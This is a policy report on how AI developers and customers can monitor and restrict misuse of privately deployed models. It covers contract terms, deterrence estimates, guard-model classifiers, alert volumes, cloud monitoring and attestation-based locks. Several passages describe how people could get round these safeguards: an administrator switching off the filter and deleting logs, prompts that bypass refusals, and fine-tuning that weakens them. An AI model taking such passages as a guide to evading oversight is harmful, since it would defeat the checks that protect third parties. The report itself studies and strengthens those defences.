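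Cohere asks customers to email its safety team if they become aware of a violation. Hosted users can also press a thumbs-down button on an output, but private customers have to email. The wording, "please notify us", reads more like a request than a duty, although a signed agreement could make notification binding.

Mistral has a right to audit customers, which Cohere's usage policy does not include. It may audit a direct customer once a year on 10 business days' notice, using its own staff or an outside firm, and the customer must give access to its premises and computers. The audit covers compliance with the whole agreement. For customers who bought through a reseller, the notice is 30 business days, the auditor must be an independent company, and the audit covers only the licence and the destruction of copies after termination. Both rights last for a year after the contract ends.

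The table sets these published terms side by side. "Not in the policy" means that a signed customer agreement may still contain the clause.

| Clause | Cohere, all products | Mistral AI, direct private customer | Mistral AI, through a partner | Apache 2.0, including Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Long list | Usage policy for audio; otherwise depends on the main agreement | Illegal use and violations of others' rights | None |
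| Reports to the developer | Requests reports of violations | Seat or node counts; leaks; serious incidents for systemic-risk models | Leaks; serious incidents for systemic-risk models | None |
| Audit | Not in the policy | Once a year, ten business days' notice | Once a year, 30 business days' notice, reseller customers only | None |
| Suspension or termination | If Cohere learns of a breach | Depends on the main agreement | Suspension for breach or risk of harm; termination after 30 days to fix a material breach | None for misuse |
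| Deletion of copies | Not in the policy | Unauthorised copies, after an audit | All copies within seven days of termination | None |
| Indemnity by the customer | Not in the policy | Yes, for breaches of the main agreement | Yes, for breaches, its own products and its data | None for ordinary use |

These documents are only part of what a private customer signs. Mistral's terms supplement an order form and a main agreement, and Cohere refers enterprise customers to their own agreements for how it handles data. A bank may have negotiated duties that outsiders cannot see, such as keeping logs for a year, or may have had an audit clause removed. A company that buys watsonx also has a commercial contract with IBM, which may add duties that the Granite licence lacks.

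### From breach to remedy

Suppose a marketing company runs a private model and uses it to write thousands of fake customer reviews. Its managers ordered the work, so unlike the bank, the company does not want to catch anyone. It bought the model through a reseller, and its contract combines Cohere's list of forbidden uses with the remedies in Mistral's partner terms.

Somebody first has to notice a breach, and on an air-gapped server that means the company's own staff. A review site might detect a pattern in the reviews, but the text would not normally show which model produced it or who ran the model. The lack of logs does the most harm at this step because every later step depends on someone noticing the breach.

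The developer then has to find out about the breach, and the managers who ordered the reviews won't report themselves. An employee who objects can write to the developer and attach copies of the prompts, which would provide much of the evidence. The police, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit might also uncover the work and tell the developer.

Next the developer has to verify the report. Without logs of its own, it has to ask for an audit, and the 30 business days' notice gives the company six weeks to delete prompts. The company could also object that the auditor is there only to count copies. Mistral could reasonably reply that it grants the licence only for use that complies with the terms, so an audit of the licence arguably covers misuse too. But neither set of Mistral's private terms requires customers to record prompts. If the company kept none, the auditor might confirm that it had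 the right number of installations but learn nothing about the reviews.

Mistral can give notice without technical access, but it must specify the breach. The company then has 30 days to fix it before Mistral can terminate the contract. The company could stop writing reviews for a month and then resume, although a second breach would make its promises less credible.

If the developer terminates the contract, the company must stop using the model, destroy every copy, including customised ones, and certify within seven days that it has done so. Six weeks' notice of an audit, 30 days to fix a breach and seven days to destroy the copies add up to about 11 weeks, not counting the audit itself. Mistral can suspend access sooner if continued use could harm anyone. But when the model runs on the company's own server, suspension removes only the legal right to use it, unless the developer has built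 in a technical way to make it expire. A dishonest manager could also sign the certificate and keep a copy on a backup disk.

A leaked copy is easier to trace. Under its partner terms, Mistral puts watermarks or similar marks in each copy of the weights it gives customers. If a copy appeared on a public website, Mistral could work out which customer it came from. Mistral cannot tell from the marks how a copy is used while it stays on the customer's infrastructure, and it states that the marks give it no access to the copy or the customer's data.

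Refusing to renew the contract also works without logs, because a developer generally needs no proof of a breach to do so. The threat matters to a customer that depends on support, security fixes and newer models, but less to one that could move to an open-weight model or was leaving anyway. The developer would also lose a paying customer on suspicion alone, and its sales team would probably object.

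### When is a breach worth the risk?

A contract can prevent a breach if the customer expects to lose more than it gains. In a simple model of deterrence, the customer stays within the rules when

*d × e × P > G*

where *d* is the chance that the developer detects the breach, *e* the chance that it succeeds in enforcing the contract after detection, *P* the penalty and *G* the customer's gain from the breach.

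These numbers are invented. The marketing company would gain $200,000 from its fake reviews. If the developer enforced the contract, the company would pay $600,000 in damages, equal to a year's fees, and spend $400,000 to replace the model, for a total loss of $1 million.

| Customer | Detection | Enforcement after detection | Penalty | Expected loss | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
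| Hosted | 50% | 80% | $1 million | $400,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Air-gapped | 5% | 50% | $1 million | $25,000 | $200,000 | No |

The penalty and the gain are the same in both rows. The air-gapped customer's expected loss is a sixteenth as large because the developer will probably never detect the breach and would struggle to prove it even if it were detected.

The penalty would have to exceed $8 million to deter the air-gapped customer on its own. Mistral's standard contract rules this out. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* quotes a clause from the September 2026 version that limits each party's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. In the example, that limit is the $600,000 already included in the penalty. A customer that bought through a partner could face a larger claim, because the partner terms do not limit liability for breaches of the licence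 or the restrictions on use.

Better evidence helps more. Suppose that an annual audit has a 30% chance of finding the breach. Together with the original 5%, this raises the chance of detection to about 34% and the expected loss to about $168,000, which is still less than the gain. If the contract instead requires logs that the company cannot alter, and these raise the chance of successful enforcement from 50% to 80%, the expected loss is only $40,000, because without an audit nobody would look at the logs. With both measures, the expected loss is $268,000, which is more than the gain. On these numbers, the developer needs to negotiate for both to make the breach unprofitable.

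The model assumes that the same party gains from the breach and bears the penalty, which is true of the marketing company but not of the bank. The bank's employee hopes to profit from the malware, but the bank would lose the AI model. The developer's contract can deter the employee only indirectly, by giving the bank a reason to supervise its staff, who may then fear dismissal or prosecution. The model also assumes that the offender cares about money. Losing a software licence will not deter someone who wants help with a chemical attack and expects to be dead or in prison afterwards.

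### Harm to people outside the contract

Contract damages normally compensate a party to the contract for its own loss, which suits commercial disputes quite well. If a customer pays for 300 seats and uses 500, Mistral has lost the fees for 200 seats, and its audit clause lets it charge those fees. If a customer keeps unauthorised copies, Mistral can order their destruction. Seats and copies are countable, and the party that suffers the loss also has the right to enforce the contract.

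If the bank employee's malware empties the accounts of 10,000 strangers, Mistral may lose only some of its reputation. The strangers have no contract with either company, and Mistral's partner terms expressly give no rights to third parties. The victims would have to rely on the general law of negligence or fraud, or on a criminal court. They would first have to find out who wrote the malware, which may be impossible if the only record of the prompts was on a server and the administrator has erased it.

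An indemnity (a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages) partly connects the two kinds of loss. Under the partner terms, if the victims sued Mistral over a customer's forbidden use, the customer would have to defend the claim and pay. A customer that expects to pay has a reason to watch its staff. But the indemnity protects Mistral first, and helps victims only if they can bring a claim and the customer has enough money. Mistral's own indemnity to its customers covers only claims that its products infringe intellectual property, so it does not cover losses if the model itself turns out to be dangerous.

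The harm can also far exceed what the customer is able to pay. Suppose a customer with $5 million in assets pays $600,000 a year for a model that somebody then uses to cause $2 billion of damage. A liability limit of one year's fees would cover 0.03% of the harm. Without a limit, the customer's entire assets would cover only 0.25%. Insurance might raise these figures, but no payment can bring back people who were killed. And because a much smaller harm could also bankrupt the customer, it has little additional financial reason to prevent the largest ones.

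When weights leak, the developer loses a valuable secret and the public may face misuse by anyone who obtains the copy. ConductAtlas reports that in August 2026 Mistral removed breaches of confidentiality from the exceptions to its liability limit. If no other exception covers weights, a direct customer that carelessly leaked them might owe Mistral no more than a year's fees, even though the leak would be irreversible. Mistral's partner terms keep the exception, so a customer that bought the same model through a reseller could owe much more.

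### OpenAI's defence agreement

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of War for classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the deployment is limited to the cloud and OpenAI runs the safeguards itself. OpenAI can update its classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers are involved in the work. It will not deploy models on edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone.

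OpenAI ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It argued that its set-up would let it "independently verify" that the department respected these limits. It also criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

The published contract language is narrower than that list. It allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but forbids using it to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause does not cover cases where none of these requires it. OpenAI relies partly on how the system is deployed to address this gap, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device. On surveillance, it relied more on the contract's wording, and in early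 March it announced an added clause prohibiting deliberate domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially purchased personal data.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the agreement. Mistral's partner terms provide the same remedy, but OpenAI would have a better chance of noticing a breach. All of this is OpenAI's account, written while it was defending the deal in public. The chance of detection depends heavily on how much of the classified traffic OpenAI's staff can read, which the statement does not specify. A bank that buys an air-gapped model to keep the developer out could not accept the same arrangement.

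## How far can the customer or its cloud provider replace the developer's monitoring?

A bank that doesn't give the developer access to its servers has to monitor its own staff. It can do this better than the developer in some ways, but monitoring takes several steps, and the developer supplies only some of them.

### The monitoring chain

If a bank has every safeguard in place, an employee who wants the assistant to write a password stealer must first log in under their own name, and the bank's access system checks that their job allows them to use the assistant. A guard model then reads the prompt and may block it. If the prompt gets through, the assistant may refuse, and if it complies, a second check screens the reply before the employee sees it. The bank's software records the exchange and alerts the security team, where someone decides whether the alert is real and suspends the account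 if it is. The bank then tells the developer, who may find that the same prompt works on every other customer's copy of the model.

| Step | Who supplies it in a private deployment | Can the customer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The customer | Yes, for instance by letting a team share one login |
| Input check | The developer or another supplier; the customer runs it | Yes |
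| Refusal | The developer, through training | No, it comes with the weights |
| Output check | The developer or another supplier; the customer runs it | Yes |
| Logging | The customer | Yes |
| Alert | The customer, often with bought software | Yes |
| Human review | The customer | Yes |
| Suspension | The customer | Yes |
| Report to the developer | The customer | Yes, unless the contract requires it |

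The model's refusal of harmful requests is the only safeguard that works from the first day without customer effort, although further training can weaken it. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft evaluates the safety of models that customers have fine-tuned and records only whether each one is fit to deploy. A customer that fine-tunes a model on private infrastructure has to arrange its own evaluation.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. If ten people share a login, even a perfect log shows only that one of them asked for malware, not which one. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can set up the same steps with mostly the same tools, but has no contract that could require them to.

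### Cohere's Safety Modes

Cohere's strict and contextual modes are instructions that its software adds to the prompt. According to Cohere's *Safety Modes*, the strict instruction prohibits hateful and misleading content and help with "regulated, controlled or illegal activities". The contextual instruction, which is the default, prohibits anything that could lead to harm. Both prohibit child sexual abuse material, and Cohere states that customers cannot adjust its built-in protections against such core harms.

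Customers could turn the modes off on older models, but Cohere removed that option with Command R7B in late 2024. When an assistant uses tools or looks things up in documents, Cohere's software applies contextual mode whatever the customer has chosen. An assistant that searches the bank's files would run under that looser instruction even if the bank had chosen strict mode. Cohere warns that it has not optimised the modes for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is switched on, and advises customers to monitor that model closely in sensitive settings.

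Safety Modes affect what the model writes, so they are part of the refusal step and don't replace an alert. If the model refuses the employee's request, the bank learns of it only if its own software records the refusal and someone reads the record.

### IBM's Granite Guardian

A guard model can supply the missing signal. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM's family of these classifiers. The customer provides a text and names a risk, and the model returns yes or no with a measure of confidence. The risks include social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content, unethical behaviour, jailbreaking and a general category for harm. Three more apply to assistants that answer from documents, such as the risk that a reply contains claims the documents don't support.

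Three people independently labelled each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs to train the classifier. People then labelled 1,000 more examples that had been hardest for its early versions. The labellers agreed least often about jailbreaking, so the training data were least reliable for prompts that people write to get past safeguards.

Padhi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.871 on tests of harmful content. This means that, given a random harmful text and a random harmless one, the classifier would score the harmful one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A bank can't predict from the AUC alone how many alerts it will get, because that also depends on where it sets the cut-off and how rare harmful prompts are.

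IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, the current version, also checks the calls that AI agents make to other software. Ollama, which distributes open models, lists it as English-only and best suited to monitoring and spot-checking. For jobs that need a faster answer, Ollama points to a smaller IBM model. Customers can write their own criteria, but Ollama advises testing these before relying on them.

### Mistral's Shieldstral

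Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. Like Granite Guardian, it is free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says it needs a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor, so it could run beside a private model even on an air-gapped server.

Many guard models have a fixed list of harms, and changing the list means retraining them. With Shieldstral the customer writes its policy as a question. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe an input with three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question, and the text or image to judge. The bank's question might be "Does this message ask for a program that steals passwords?" Shieldstral produces one number for "yes" (*y*) and one for "no" (*n*), and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

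*s = e^y / (e^y + e^n)*

If *y* is 2 higher than *n*, the score is 0.88. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as a violation. A bank that wants fewer alerts can raise the cut-off, but will then miss more real cases.

Mistral trained the classifier partly on pairs of easily confused questions to teach it to apply one policy at a time. The same text about arson might appear with a question about violence, answered "yes", and again with a question about a neighbouring harm, answered "no". SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) gives an example closer to the bank's problem. One text explains how to write and deploy ransomware, while a nearly identical one analyses ransomware so that defenders can detect it, and a bank's security staff need this second kind of text every day.

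Mistral reported its results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that break the policy) and recall (the share of violations the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%.

| Test | Shieldstral, 3 billion parameters | Strongest competitor named |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | 84.9% | 84.9%, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion |
| Images, with or without text | 83.8% | 77.6%, OmniGuard, 7 billion |
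| Adapting to a new policy | 91.3% | 94.1%, GPT-OSS-Safeguard |

The last test matters most to a customer with its own rules. Mistral created 52 categories of harm separately from those used in training, and had different language models write the test texts. Shieldstral had to distinguish each harm from the one most similar to it. It came second to GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it is slower and more expensive to run on every prompt. Mistral designed this test and ran all the comparisons itself, so an independent replication would be useful.

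Shieldstral is much weaker in some languages. On multilingual tests of prompts, it scored 91.4% in English and 85.6% in French, but 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. It scored 94.1% on Indonesian replies, so an Indonesian bank that checked only prompts would probably miss a lot that checking replies would catch.

### Biological, chemical and serious cyber misuse

Neither of Cohere's two instructions mentions biological or chemical weapons. Strict mode would cover them under illegal activities and contextual mode under harmful outcomes, but Cohere's page has no test results for either mode. IBM's list has no separate category for biological, chemical or cyber misuse, though its general harm category should catch the most obvious requests. A customer could also write its own criterion, but few banks employ anyone who could test one on biological weapons.

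Only Shieldstral has published scores for these subjects. On the adaptation test it scored 93.6% for weapons of mass destruction, 93.7% for hacking and 89.2% for malware. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored higher on all three, including 99.2% for malware. Language models wrote every text in this test by turning harmless sentences into harmful ones. The subject closest to weapons of mass destruction was conventional weapons, so a high score there mainly shows that Shieldstral can distinguish between the two.

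A capable misuser would probably not mention a weapon and might ask what looks like an ordinary laboratory question. Whether that question is alarming would depend on who asked it and what else they had asked that month. Shieldstral judges one text at a time, and Calvi and colleagues report no test on requests like this. Mistral's scores are reasonable evidence that the tool would catch a careless employee, but weak evidence that it would stop a trained chemist.

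### Ten thousand alerts a day

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a large bank has 50,000 employees who each send 20 prompts a day, and one of those million prompts is dangerous. The guard model catches 90% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

The monitor will wrongly flag about 10,000 prompts a day and correctly flag at most one, so an alert has roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of being real.

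Reading these alerts at two minutes each would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 people. If the bank assigned ten people, they could read 2,400 alerts a day. Choosing at random, they would find the dangerous prompt about 22% of the time, although the classifier flags it 90% of the time. They would also see only false alarms for days at a time, and would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them carefully.

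Amazon ran into this problem on a larger scale when it scanned billions of pieces of public content for child sexual abuse material before training its models. It flagged 1,098,047 items, removed them and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports. People then reviewed the items and confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon has since changed its detection system to reduce them.

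The false-alarm rate in a real office can't be determined from the published scores, but Shieldstral's rate can be estimated for one of Mistral's validation sets. An untrained model that flagged nothing was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the texts were violations. The finished classifier found 85.7% of these, and 92% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one in eight of the other texts. Those texts were hard cases that often described a different harm, so ordinary office prompts should trigger false alarms far less often. But because most texts in the set were violations, the 92% precision is a poor guide to precision at a bank where one prompt in a million is a violation.

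A bank could shorten the queue, for example, by running a small classifier on everything and a slower, more accurate one on whatever the first one flags. If the second check dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, 500 alerts would remain, enough for about two reviewers. The bank would then catch 81% of dangerous prompts instead of 90%.

The bank could also count alerts per person. Over ten working days, an honest employee sends 200 prompts and sets off about two false alarms. An employee who asks for malware every evening sets off about nine real alerts on top of those. If the bank reviewed only people with nine or more alerts, it would look at about a dozen honest employees and would catch the offender about 94% of the time. These figures assume that false alarms fall at random, which they don't. Security staff who discuss malware all day would top the list every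 fortnight, so the bank would need to treat them separately. Counting alerts also doesn't help catch a person who needs only one answer.

Blocking every flagged prompt would save reviewers time, but it would also block 10,000 harmless requests a day, and employees would look for another tool. Cohere treats excessive refusal as a potential harm, for instance when a model declines to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones.

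### What the customer knows and what the developer knows

A customer such as a bank can interpret an alert using information the developer doesn't have. It knows whether the person asking about ransomware works in security or handed in their notice last week, and it can speak to their manager the same afternoon. It also knows what the assistant is for and can write its policy to match. For example, a question about a toxic compound is routine at a drug company but unusual at a marketing agency.

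The developer's advantage is that it can compare traffic from many accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one will work. Anthropic argues that classifiers also need to analyze many requests together to detect espionage and extortion campaigns. Suppose an attacker steals logins at five companies and, in one evening, sends two similar suspicious requests from each. Each company would see two alerts among thousands, while a developer hosting all five would see ten similar requests.

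When each customer runs a private copy of the model, nobody can compare findings across customers unless the customers share them. A jailbreak discovered at one bank may work on every other customer's copy of the same model, but the developer can warn those customers only if the bank reports it. This is the strongest practical reason to require customers, by contract, to report what they find.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan to divide monitoring between Anthropic and the customer. The customer can keep its activity logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen logins. The customer's own staff review the flags, so no Anthropic employee has to read the traffic.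 Anthropic developed the plan with more than 100 customers, many of whom wanted reviewers who were already cleared to see legal or medical material.

The scheme covers models that Anthropic or a cloud company hosts. A similar division might work for a private deployment if the developer delivered its detection software with the model and kept it up to date. On an air-gapped server, someone would have to carry in each update, and the software could look for patterns only in that one customer's usage. AWS's abuse-detection page still describes customer-held keys and storage as planned features, so there is no public record yet of how well customers handle the flags.

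### What cloud platforms monitor

When a cloud company hosts the model through a service such as Bedrock, it can take over part of the developer's monitoring. This does not apply to a virtual private cloud.

In a June 2026 version of its documentation, AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated. Classifiers labelled prompts and outputs with a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS looked for recurring behaviour. It said it might share these classifier metrics with the model's developer, but never the prompts or outputs. A developer might have learned, for example, that malware flags had doubled, without seeing the flagged requests.

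In a newer version of the text, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, in addition to the retention for Claude Fable 5. This version doesn't mention sharing metrics, so it is unclear whether developers still receive them. If a customer has set retention to zero, Bedrock blocks its requests to models that require retention.

Microsoft monitors the models it sells directly on Azure, including OpenAI's. Filters check prompts and replies as they pass through, and a separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts for review. Other AI models review these by default, and Microsoft employees review them where necessary. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also based there. Approved customers can opt out of storage and human review, though automated review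 may continue. Microsoft acknowledges in its abuse-monitoring documentation that detection may then be less accurate.

Microsoft notifies the customer of possible abuse and can restrict the customer's access, but it does not share prompts or outputs with OpenAI or the other developers. For partner models such as Mistral's, Microsoft also runs the servers and processes the prompts. Neither AWS nor Microsoft describes a process for telling a developer which customer has misused its model, so a developer that moves from its own platform to one of these clouds may never learn what the cloud provider's monitoring finds.

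The amount of monitoring also differs between platforms. Google Cloud's own classifier for Claude checks only images in requests, and only for suspected child sexual abuse material, according to its *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Anthropic ships separate safety filters with its models, so on that platform these cover most other harms.

Cloud hosts are most effective at cutting off access. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been available for three days. Anthropic cited a US export-control directive. AWS has since listed Fable 5 among its models again. No host could have withdrawn copies on customers' own servers, and buyers of sovereign AI are paying for that independence.

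The bank still has work of its own to do when it uses a host. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* assigns AWS responsibility for incidents in the service and leaves the customer to handle those on its own side.

### When the person in charge is the misuser

The chain works best when an ordinary employee misuses the model, because the employer wants to catch the misuse and controls every step. Cohere's view that misuse is unlikely inside companies is most plausible in this case.

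An insider who runs the system is harder to catch. The bank's model administrator could switch off the guard model for ten minutes, make the request and delete the record. The usual defence is to divide the work. The server sends a copy of each log entry to a second system that the administrator cannot alter, and a security team that doesn't report to the administrator reads the alerts, including any alert that logging has stopped. A large bank already divides duties this way for payments. A company of 20 people may have one technician who installs the model, holds the passwords and would receive the alerts, so nobody else would check what the technician does.

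None of this helps if the customer itself is misusing the model. The marketing company that writes fake reviews controls every safeguard except the model's refusal, and has no reason to install the others. Better tools make no difference if the company can simply not install Shieldstral, and flags sent only to the customer would reach the managers who had ordered the work. If the model ran on Bedrock, AWS could still notice the misuse and suspend the account.

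Someone who downloads an open-weight model to do the same work is in a similar position, except that the developer doesn't know they exist. Any token counts a private customer shares would hardly help either, because thousands of fake reviews produce about the same count as thousands of honest product descriptions.

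## Can a developer keep a technical hold on a model in someone else's data centre?

A developer can keep some technical control over a model that runs on a customer's hardware. Google, for example, offers a version of its Gemini model that shuts down if it loses contact with Google for more than half an hour. In many private deployments, though, the developer seems to lose all technical control once the model leaves its machines. How much control a developer keeps depends on what it builds into the software before delivery and on what the customer will accept.

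### Licence keys and signed software

The simplest control is a licence key. Cohere's *Private Deployment* says that a new customer receives a key and a list of the containers it can download with it. If Cohere cancelled the key, the customer would presumably get no new versions. But Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* tells customers they can copy a downloaded container anywhere, including into an air-gapped network. Cohere's sample commands for starting a model don't use the key again. The key therefore controls delivery, and a copy already on the bank's server would keep working.

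Some commercial software also checks an expiry date each time it starts. This works without a network and gives the supplier a regular chance to refuse renewal. Most companies would respect the check, since removing it would be a deliberate breach of contract, but it runs on a machine the customer administers, so a dishonest customer with skilled staff might get round it. Cohere's guide to its containers doesn't mention an expiry date.

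Developers can also sign their containers. A signature shows who made a package and that nobody has altered it since, which mainly protects the customer against intruders. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how customers carry the software's files in on a portable drive and compare a checksum, a short code computed from each file, to confirm that it arrived intact. Neither method stops anyone from running an old version. A developer can withhold updates, but a customer that misuses a model may be happy with the version it has.

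### Counts and logs

Besides asking customers for usage counts, as Mistral does, a developer can build reporting into its software. In NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, part of a design for running closed models on customers' servers, the developer decides which events its software emits, and the server operator decides whether to collect them. The records cover speed, errors and processor use, but not prompts or replies. They also include the software version behind each request for a decryption key. The version may be more useful for safety than a token count. If researchers found a fault after delivery, a developer that received these records could see which customers still ran the faulty version and contact them.

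Some customers don't want to share even usage counts. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises on-premises Gemini under a single licence per server, "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". Counts can be sensitive because an outsider who saw a sudden rise in use at a defence ministry at three in the morning could infer that something was happening.

Alternatively, the customer could keep full logs on its own systems and show them to an inspector when there is cause. Full logs would be much better evidence than counts, and the customer would not have to send the developer any prompts. The software could number and sign each entry so that an inspector would notice a gap. NVIDIA's design would have to change, because NVIDIA recommends that logging of prompts and replies stay off by default.

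### How attestation works

A developer can keep a firmer hold by delivering the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. The machine needs a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates so that even the server's administrator cannot read its memory. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the process in twelve steps, which come down to these:

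1. The developer signs the software, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The software supplier and the server's operator register fingerprints of the approved set-up.
2. The customer's server starts the software inside the isolated area. As it loads, the hardware measures it, computing a fingerprint of the firmware, the program and its settings. Any change produces a different fingerprint.
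3. A verifier sends the server a random number, which the server includes in its evidence so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The hardware signs the evidence with a key embedded in the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the registered ones. It rejects out-of-date evidence, unexpected firmware and disabled security features.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the protected memory, where the software unlocks the weights.

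A customer that operates the server helps register the fingerprints that the verifier will later check. The developer therefore has to review those fingerprints, or the customer could influence the standard its own machine must meet.

NVIDIA's sequence ends when the model starts taking requests and has no step for taking the key back. The developer could refuse the key at the next restart, but a server may run for months without restarting. To set a time limit, the developer has to write software that stops unless it regularly renews its approval from the developer. The hardware measures this check with the rest of the program, so a customer who removed it would change the fingerprint and not get the key at the next start.

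Companies can already buy much of this. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce that its confidential containers are generally available for the H100 and H200 processors, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using the technology to protect model weights on premises. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports 98% of the performance of an unprotected system, but this is the seller's own figure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* is a design study rather than a product, and covers how to protect both users' data and model weights.

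### What attestation proves

Cohere already uses attestation, but to let customers check Cohere's servers. The customer's software verifies the server before sending data to one of Cohere's encrypted dedicated instances. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* says this check shows that the hardware is genuine, its security settings are on and it is running the expected code, but "that code still has to be trustworthy".

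A developer could use the same proof to make the marketing company keep its filter, by putting a guard model inside the approved software and sending every prompt through it. If the company removed the guard model, the fingerprint would change and the key service would refuse the key. But the company could leave the filter on and still write fake reviews, because each one reads like an ordinary review. Attestation can confirm that the filter is running, but not that the requests it allows are harmless. A prompt that gets round the model's refusal would also work just as well inside the protected area. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists weaknesses in the application itself among the risks that NVIDIA's containers do not address.

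Fine-tuning is a further difficulty because it can weaken the model's refusals without any change to the program. To prevent this, a developer would have to leave out the fine-tuning tools or approve each retrained version before it could run.

The protected software could also count how many prompts the guard model flags and send the developer only the total. The customer could not easily falsify this number, and the developer could make renewal depend on receiving it. None of the products described here does this, and the developer would probably learn little from a total alone. At the large bank in the earlier example, the guard model raised about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if these occurred at random, their number would typically vary by about 100 from day to day, so the developer would not notice one employee asking for malware every evening. Separate counts for each user, without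 names, would work better. The developer might learn that one user had set off eleven alerts in a fortnight and ask the bank to find out who it was.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists risks that the locks leave open, including information that leaks through the hardware's timing and attacks by someone with deep physical access to the chips. Cohere adds that only the suppliers can inspect some of the low-level firmware. The list covers servers that Cohere manages and customers normally can't touch. In a private deployment, the customer has the machine in its own building, so physical access matters much more. The locks should still stop an administrator from casually copying the weights, but a developer should not assume they would stop a well-funded state.

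### Gemini on the customer's premises

Google keeps tight technical control over a connected version of Gemini that runs on hardware the customer buys. Google Cloud describes the model as running inside protected virtual machines. The hardware must match one exact configuration, a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The documented release supports one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer's data stay on its premises, while Google manages the software.

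The server exchanges a regular signal with Google, called a heartbeat, to confirm its attestation. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. Google presents this as a security measure and doesn't describe using it against a customer who breaks the rules. But if Google can refuse the attestation, it can presumably shut down the machines in the customer's data centre, even though it cannot see the prompts.

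Cirrascale, a cloud company that works with Google, also offers Gemini on a server that can run without a network connection. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the server in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The weights exist only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the server shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers receive new versions of Gemini over a private connection, or on a replacement server if they can never connect.

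These are the seller's claims, made when the product entered preview in April 2026. Driggers did not explain how a disconnected server reloads the model after a power cut. The design protects Google's weights, but without a connection Google can't see how anyone uses the model or stop it remotely. To withdraw the model, Google would have to rely on the customer returning the machine or on a time limit built in beforehand, which Driggers did not mention.

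### Instances that the developer runs

A dedicated instance needs no such lock, because the customer never receives the weights. Cohere launched its version, Model Vault, on 28 January 2026 (Cohere, *Introducing Model Vault*, 2026). Cohere's *Model Vault with North* describes an arrangement in which the customer keeps its documents, agents and workplace application (North) on its own network and sends requests to a model that Cohere runs.

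Cohere advertises Model Vault on the same page as its on-premises and virtual private cloud deployments, but for safety they are quite different. Cohere itself can update or stop a model in a vault. It may not know what people use the model for, because zero data retention is on by default, according to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*.

Whoever operates the infrastructure can still stop the encrypted version, but can see almost nothing of what customers use it for. Cohere promises in its *Encrypted Vault Overview* that neither it nor the cloud operator can read prompts or replies. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the information still visible includes the speed of the service, how heavily customers use it, and the timing and volume of traffic. If a customer of an encrypted vault asked for malware every evening, Cohere could cut off the whole vault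 within minutes, but it would be no more likely to notice the requests than if the model ran on the customer's own premises.

Mistral also offers a dedicated version of its assistant, Le Chat Enterprise. Mistral AI's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS* describes this version as a virtual private cloud that Mistral manages, so it is still a hosted service. The self-hosted version runs entirely in the customer's environment.

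The table compares these means of control for closed models only, since a lock on an open-weight model such as IBM's Granite would be pointless.

| Means | What the developer sees | Withdrawal | Protects weights from the customer | Keeps prompts private | Works offline | Commercial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
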